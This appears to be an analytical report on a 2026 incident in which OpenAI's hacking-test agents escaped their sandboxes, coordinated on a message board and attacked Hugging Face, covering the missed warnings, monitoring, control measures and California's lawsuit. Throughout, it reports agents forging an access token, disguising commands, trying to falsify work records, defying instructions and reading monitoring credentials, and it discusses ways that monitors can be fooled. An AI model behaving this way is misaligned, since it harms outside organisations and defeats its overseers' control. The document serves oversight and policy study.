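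The sighting in late May came early enough for a response to affect training. Closing the message board and the route to the internet at that point would have given the research model less practice using them. But models that had already learned to improvise ways of communicating might have started another board elsewhere.

After 5 July, OpenAI would almost certainly have prevented the attack if it had taken the stricter step of keeping its hacking tests switched off until the repository had no connection to the internet. It did something similar after the attack, when it blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and then removed Artifactory from them. Doing this in early July would have delayed the tests, and executives had already told the two employees that the tests needed to go quickly.

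The employees' emails compare well with the other warnings as a guide to preventing the attack, even though they seem to have been the vaguest of the internal ones. A monitor that reads what agents are planning could have caught them whichever flaw they used, while repairing a flaw only helps against attacks that use it.

### What a newer monitor would have done

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have urgently alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is the best published support for the idea that monitoring could have prevented the attack.

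"More than a day" could mean 25 hours or 70, so such a page might not have come before the escape, which happened about 76 hours before the first break-in. It might also have come too late for another victim. At 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents ran commands inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online.

The estimate also overstates how good the monitor is. OpenAI writes that in reviewing old runs it improved its recall of this kind of behaviour (the share of real cases caught) "with the benefit of hindsight". Its current monitor presumably draws on the same lessons, and a monitor tuned on the July attack should be good at catching it. The result does not show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of misbehaviour by agents.

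A monitor can also catch more real cases by raising more alarms, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its estimate. If a batch had 20,000 well-behaved agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would get 200 false alarms. Hacking tests make false alarms harder to avoid, because an agent that is following the rules is still trying to break into something.

Even so, the July agents were not hard to catch. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", according to Wijk and colleagues. Six hours after the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted there. If a mediocre monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each of those agents, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one alert would have been 1 − 0.95⁷⁶, or about 98%. The chances were not independent, because copies of one model tend to write alike, so a monitor that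 misses one may miss them all. But an ordinary monitor, switched on in time, would probably have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

### What people would have done with the alert

OpenAI's staff responded very differently to two alerts. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and they let the test run. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

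Agents this fast can do a lot during a response that takes five and a half hours. In the attack on Hugging Face, they carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. While responders investigated on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Still, with more than a day's notice, a response of that length would have been quick enough to protect Hugging Face.

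So the value of the extra monitoring depends on whether staff would have behaved as they did on 27 June or as they did on 19 July. The second seems more likely, because by 8 July they had just found that agents had taken over the repository, and an alert about agents gathering there again would have been hard to dismiss. But this is far from certain, because the leaders of the response did not know that the first message board had existed.

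### What the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have done

OpenAI also tested the protections that it puts on the models it sells. It reports that:

- its filters would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe;
- the software and standing instructions it uses in its products can cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 100 times;
- "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

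The filters were not a realistic remedy. They would have blocked the hacking that ExploitGym exists to measure.

The standing instructions are more promising, because an agent can obey an instruction to stay within bounds and still attack its assigned target. But the ExploitGym agents had already been told to use only the specified weakness, and they worked hard to get around that instruction. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are tens of thousands of agents. About 700 joined the attack, so the same reduction would have left about seven. Seven agents would have achieved much less than 700 working together, but a single agent found the Hugging Face logins.

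OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It does not say which model it used to test standing instructions, and it had stopped running the research model by 25 July. The figure may therefore come from models that were already less inclined to misbehave.

OpenAI could have used auto-review on the tests too, though it would have slowed them somewhat. OpenAI tried it on records of past runs, in which the agents could not react to it. Live agents would have looked for another way when a command was blocked, and some of the July agents had learned to disguise which commands they were running.

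### Why the forum, login and chat flaws did not cause the attack

According to OpenAI's published account, the agents got from the sandboxes to the package repository and then to the open internet, where they used exposed Hugging Face logins and flaws in Hugging Face's servers. The account doesn't mention a help forum, a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on or access to ChatGPT users' chats. The agents also took credentials for a workplace messaging service, but it was Hugging Face's, not the Slack that Hacktron described having access to.

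This description comes from OpenAI, which could have left something out. But in its own investigation, Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's repository and an outside account that the agents had used for storage, which supports OpenAI's description of the route. It would also have been strange for the agents to go through the forum if they already had a way out.

Both outside reports also came after the attack, so even fixing the flaws immediately would not have prevented it. The researchers' complaints can therefore support only the broader claim that OpenAI neglected security in general and that the attack was one result.

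### The case that OpenAI neglected security

Employees and outside researchers told the Times that the company's handling of the emails was part of a habit of not taking security seriously, 凤凰网 reports. As an argument about the attack, the claim has four steps:

1. OpenAI's accounts, products and test environment all had serious weaknesses.
2. People told the company about such weaknesses, and it was slow or dismissive.
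3. The weaknesses and the poor responses had a common cause, which was that OpenAI put speed ahead of security.
4. A company with better priorities would have monitored or isolated its tests properly, and would probably have prevented the attack.

The first step is easy to defend. The package repository and the help forum had a similar fault: one login gave access to too much. Some of the weaknesses were also ordinary. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines using a publicly known flaw in its operating system, Linux, that OpenAI had not yet patched.

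The evidence for the second step is mixed. The emails and Objective-See's stalled report support it well, but OpenAI fixed Hacktron's login flaw within a day. The outside reports are evidence of OpenAI's habits before the attack only if those habits had not changed since. That is a reasonable assumption, because a company under that much scrutiny would be more likely to get better at handling reports than worse.

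Joshua Saxe thinks OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about protecting itself, and his opinion supports the third step. Daniel Kokotajlo said the problem was in one sense specific to OpenAI, and the company's own report supports his complaint about how it trained its models. Neither man is known to have seen how OpenAI decided what to monitor, so their views on the cause are informed opinions rather than evidence. Marcus goes further and argues that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be liable if it doesn't act.

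Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has offered a different explanation. He said the attack showed that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real hacking, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’*. A company can make that mistake while taking security seriously. But the two employees had complained that monitoring was too weak to show how advanced the models were. If they were right, OpenAI underestimated its models partly because it had neglected security.

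### The unknown flaws

The most natural defence of OpenAI is that the agents escaped through a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew about and so nobody could have patched. A company that took security very seriously might have run the same software.

This defence works well for the first break-in to the repository but less well for the escape on 8 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents could find new flaws in the product, because they had just done so. The agents found at least three previously unknown flaws between 26 June and 13 July, and waiting to patch each one would not have been enough. OpenAI now writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that the need for isolation and limited access is as great as ever. Those are old rules in computer security, and following them does not require predicting a particular flaw.

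### Warnings that nobody hears about

Reporters looked for ignored warnings after the attack, and they were likely to find some, because staff at any large technology company raise many worries and most come to nothing. If executives received 100 warnings in a year and two later seemed right, reporting only those two would make the executives look reckless, even if they had handled the other 98 sensibly. Nobody has published how many warnings OpenAI's executives received or how many they acted on.

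This objection considerably weakens the second step of the argument. It matters less for the emails, because the case for acting on them doesn't depend on whether they came true. OpenAI already had monitors and was running a hacking test with its usual protections off, so turning the monitors on would have been sensible even if the agents had never escaped. The objection also applies less to the internal alerts, which come from OpenAI's own chronology rather than from sources reporters sought out.

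### Similar incidents at other companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, 凤凰网 reports. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The problem was visible before July. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented 44 incidents at major developers. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the report's conclusion about rogue deployments applied to all four companies in the study.

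If companies with different managers and habits had similar escapes, something they share probably explains much of the problem. They all train models to persist at hard tasks, and they were all testing those models in sandboxes built for weaker ones. This weakens the fourth step, because it suggests that a typical competitor in OpenAI's place might not have prevented the attack either. Kokotajlo himself said that other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI could still be at fault, though, because the whole industry may have been careless.

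Critics can reply that OpenAI's record is worse than the others'. By late September it had the largest number of known cases of worrying behaviour, according to 凤凰网. In about a dozen, its systems broke into organisations or tried to, and the targets included US government agency websites. Experts told the Times that some of OpenAI's cases were among the most disturbing.

A count of known incidents is a poor measure of how careless a company is, because a company that runs more agents will have more incidents, and one that searches its records will find more. On 16 September OpenAI announced six further incidents of deceptive behaviour, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that later that month OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. With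 that many cases still under review, the ranking of companies could easily change. A fair comparison would need the number of serious incidents per million agent runs, with every company searching equally hard, and no such figures exist.

OpenAI's candour doesn't fully explain its total, however. The company confirmed the German wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). The scale of the July attack also doesn't depend on how anyone counts. Agents from several companies got out of a test, but about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together over three days.

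### What the independent inquiry left out

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research cannot settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, as the Times's sources allege.

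OpenAI chose the dates as well. Blumenthal complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. The formal period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the complaint is fair in substance. The investigators did obtain the record of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access in June. OpenAI also extended their visit from the planned two days to six. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

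They could not run the research model that did most of the damage. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. So the estimates for the newer monitor and the product safeguards are OpenAI's own, and the company has not said whether its outside advisers checked them.

METR had asked for much more in late July. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and find the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation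 to take weeks or months.

Which remedy will work depends on why the model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple rule that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the rule, and its developer would need stronger and more expensive protections. The July agents knew they were breaking the rules, so simple blocks would probably have done more to delay them than to stop them.

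Even the investigation METR proposed would mainly explain the models' behaviour. To find out whether the executives' answer to the emails made a difference, someone would also have to learn who decided to run the tests without the monitors, what that person knew about the employees' concerns, and how long it would have taken to switch the monitors on.

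## OpenAI's later changes and California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August ends with a plan to prevent another attack like the one in July. OpenAI presented the measures as lessons from the attack, but most of them also address earlier warnings to the company. The plan does not mention the two employees' emails.

OpenAI listed nearly all the measures under "Changes made", but many of the entries describe work it was still doing or had only promised. The table therefore follows the wording of each entry, not the heading.

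| Measure | Earlier warning it answers | In place by 26 August | Still being built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter isolation | Internet access seen in late May; takeover found on 5 July | A ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work; two layers of network controls | Isolating or replacing the shared services that sandboxes use |
| Wider chain-of-thought monitoring | The employees' emails; METR's report of May | Monitors on training and evaluations of the most advanced models | Monitors on every model connected to tools |
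| Fast notification, with power to stop tests | Alert of 27 June | Round-the-clock paging for severe alerts; responders may end a test | Automatic shutdown if nobody responds; a tool for halting tests across the company |
| Clear chain of decision | Advice of 27 June; restart of 7 July | An older, more general incident plan | Rules on what staff must escalate and who may pause or restart a test |

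### How well the measures fit the warnings

The isolation rules deal with the indirect route to the internet, through the package repository, that let the agents out. OpenAI now bans such routes for high-risk work and wants its layers of control to work independently. On 9 July, two agents each gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet, so it got around them by exploiting the repository.

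One opening remains, because high-risk tests may still use a service that supplies cached web content when a task needs it. In May, agents used a similar service, WebCache, to write files to Hugging Face with other people's logins. A service that only returns stored pages would be much harder to misuse this way. OpenAI seems to intend that for its riskiest tests, since it mentions live fetching only for other work.

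The wider monitoring is close to what the two employees seem to have wanted, but it isn't necessarily reliable. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A METR researcher had fooled monitors at Anthropic with modest effort. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that only an intruder should touch. They work even when a model's written reasoning looks innocent.

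OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have reversed the decision of 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass between the flag and the pause. At the average speed of the attack on Hugging Face, agents would take about 290 actions in that hour, and about 1,600 in the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July before responders began stopping the runs.

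But the rule might not have applied on 27 June, because OpenAI describes it as part of chain-of-thought monitoring, and that day's alert came from a tool that monitors network traffic. In August, OpenAI was still developing escalation rules for such security signals.

The rules for who decides what in an incident were the least finished part of the plan. OpenAI wrote that it "will" settle which teams must respond and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The new protocol will also cover misbehaviour that an employee notices, which would have helped the team that saw the message board in late May. It would have been less help to the two employees who emailed executives, because they were complaining about the monitoring itself, and OpenAI describes no separate route for such complaints.

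The plan also does not deal with impossible tasks, which the ExploitGym paper had described in May. OpenAI promises to train its models to exploit graders less, but it does not promise to remove tasks that no model has solved.

### From the failed safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September, about a month after publishing the plan, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep a model off the internet. It also paused training, and on 28 September it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

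The failure counts against the isolation measures, which OpenAI had described more firmly than any other part of the plan as being in place. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the plan, because OpenAI had designed its layers on the assumption that any one of them might fail, and a monitor that catches an escaped model within minutes has worked. A fair judgement would depend on how long the model was online before anyone noticed and whether staff then stopped it within the promised time.

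Executives had put the release schedule first when they answered the emails, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a change, though companies also hold back products for commercial and technical reasons. The decision came a day before the Times published its article, but OpenAI may have known the article was coming, because reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI had solved containment, because a model can be safe enough to sell and still be dangerous to test with its protections off. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when a version of it with reduced safeguards took part in the July attack.

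### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had already opened a formal investigation when the Times article appeared. His office subpoenaed OpenAI the next day, 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, his office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

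The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, and California argues that everyone who uses an internet-connected computer is exposed to OpenAI's experiments.

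California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet tested them without the safeguards it puts on its products. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and California calls that assurance misleading. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

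OpenAI's own account of the missed alerts and the monitors it did not use in the tests supports much of this. The accusation that OpenAI misled the public is harder to assess because it depends on what OpenAI promised, to whom, and whether those promises covered research models.

California writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but OpenAI wrote in August that it had detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The difference probably matters little to the case, since OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days either way.

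#### What California wants

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement separately for each of a million customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. The court order could matter more than the money, because it could impose testing rules that OpenAI could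 not drop to meet a launch date.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those losses of control, or about a third. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and its contact with affected organisations, as Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). It said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

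The independent investigation does not answer the central accusation, because its terms excluded the safeguards. The objection to being singled out is stronger, since other companies' agents have also escaped from tests. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four non-profits and dated four days before the state's suit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as defendants along with OpenAI.

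OpenAI's argument can also be used against it: if every lab has trouble containing its agents, a lab should find that trouble easier to foresee. But this reply is weaker for July than for November, because most of the known escapes at other companies became public after the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Whether the suit relies on the emails

In the summary that opens its complaint, California does not mention the two employees' emails or the reports from Hacktron and the Objective-See Foundation, but it quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. That forecast is about AI in general, and an executive could not have used it to decide what to fix before the July tests. Bonta later wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's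 *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The phrase could refer equally to the emails or to the internal alerts of May to July.

By California's account, OpenAI had given the state only messages to outsiders by the time of the suit. If that is accurate, OpenAI had not handed over the employees' emails, which were internal. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get them, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and ask the judge to enforce the demand.

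### What makes an attack foreseeable

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have seen that this kind of harm was likely enough to guard against, even without predicting exactly how it would happen. A landlord who ignores a loose step can foresee that a tenant will fall, without knowing which tenant or on what day.

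So California has to show that an escape followed by damage to someone else's computers was a fairly obvious danger, even if nobody at OpenAI expected agents to attack Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked. The zero-day is a poor defence to that claim, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software.

Foreseeability matters mainly in negligence law, and California has not based its case on negligence. It still matters to the nuisance claim, because a court is more likely to find conduct unreasonable if the danger was plain at the time. It also matters to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a promise of strict control is worse if the company had reason to doubt it.

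#### Why the kind of warning matters

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If postponing a test would cost $1 million and an escape would do $50 million of damage, postponing is worthwhile when the chance of an escape is above 2%.

A general report that agents sometimes break out of sandboxes might raise an executive's estimate of the risk from 1% to 1.5%, which would not change the decision. News that agents had taken over the company's package repository might raise it to 20%. The more specific warning also makes acting less disruptive, because the executive can shut off one system and leave other work running. A report that arrives after the attack has neither effect, because a court has to judge the decision by what the company could have known at the time.

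It also matters who received the warning, because a court may judge executives more harshly for choosing to carry on after reading one than for an oversight. The emails could therefore be valuable to California, but only if they were specific. General complaints about poor monitoring would show that executives knew of a weakness, but not that they knew how likely an escape was.

The takeover of the package repository, which OpenAI found on 5 July, is probably stronger evidence. It was specific, it came before the escape, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. The company's leaders did not know about the message board, but that may not help OpenAI much in court. California law generally treats a company as having notice of what its staff learn in their work and ought to pass on. The responders on 27 June learned of the board and ought to have told someone.

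Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about another set of alleged warnings, which would be even stronger if true. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, they cited reports that an agent had left later versions of itself instructions for escaping its restrictions, that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, and that staff had struggled to oversee many fast-moving evaluations. They drew these allegations from public reporting and technical findings, so their letter adds no independent evidence that any of this happened.

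Hacktron's and Objective-See's reports came too late to make the July attack foreseeable. They could still have some bearing on the court order, which concerns the danger OpenAI poses now, but evidence about failed test safeguards in September would be far more relevant than a flaw in a help forum.

### Legal protection for employees who warn

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models, with extra duties for those earning more than $500 million a year, including OpenAI. These duties require OpenAI to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on their reports. In most cases, OpenAI must also tell its officers and directors about such reports at least once a quarter.

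The law forbids a company to punish employees for taking a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

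The emails went to top executives, who would probably count as managers under the law. Whether the law protected the two employees depends on their jobs and on what they wrote. A tester who warned that an unmonitored model could carry out a devastating cyberattack would have a good case, but an engineer who wrote that monitoring was poor and test scores unreliable might have no case. The emails would also need to date from 2026, which is likely but not certain.

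The employees might have a second route to protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework is reporting a breach of the law. A watchdog made a similar accusation in February 2026, claiming that OpenAI had violated SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

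Even where the law protects an employee who gives a warning, it does not require executives to act on it. The law would have barred OpenAI from firing the two employees for a protected warning, but not from running the tests on schedule. If executives don't act on a warning, an employee who wants to stay protected has to take it to the government, not to a newspaper.

In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to make sure that employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct faced no retaliation, and to stop the tests behind the attack until it could show they were safe. The coalition also told OpenAI to preserve its documents and communications about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If the emails fall within that demand, OpenAI should still have them.

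#### Reporting incidents to the state

SB 53 also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

It is debatable whether the July attack qualifies. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it must not occur in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The attack may fit this part because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their work, and ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company, with no injuries,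 falls far short of a catastrophe.

The takeover of the package repository raises the same question. An agent had gained administrator rights by submitting a forged access token, which is arguably a deception that defeated a control. If that was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it by 20 July, 15 days after discovering it. But a report filed that day would have reached the state a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

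A stricter law could require companies to monitor tests or report escapes sooner, but it would also cost more to follow. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the staff, technology and internal committees needed for such rules would burden smaller developers and protect established companies like OpenAI from competition. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 while pushing for fewer state requirements. The burden on smaller developers is a reason to exempt them, as SB 53 partly does, but a weak reason to exempt a company that runs tens of thousands of agents in a single evaluation.
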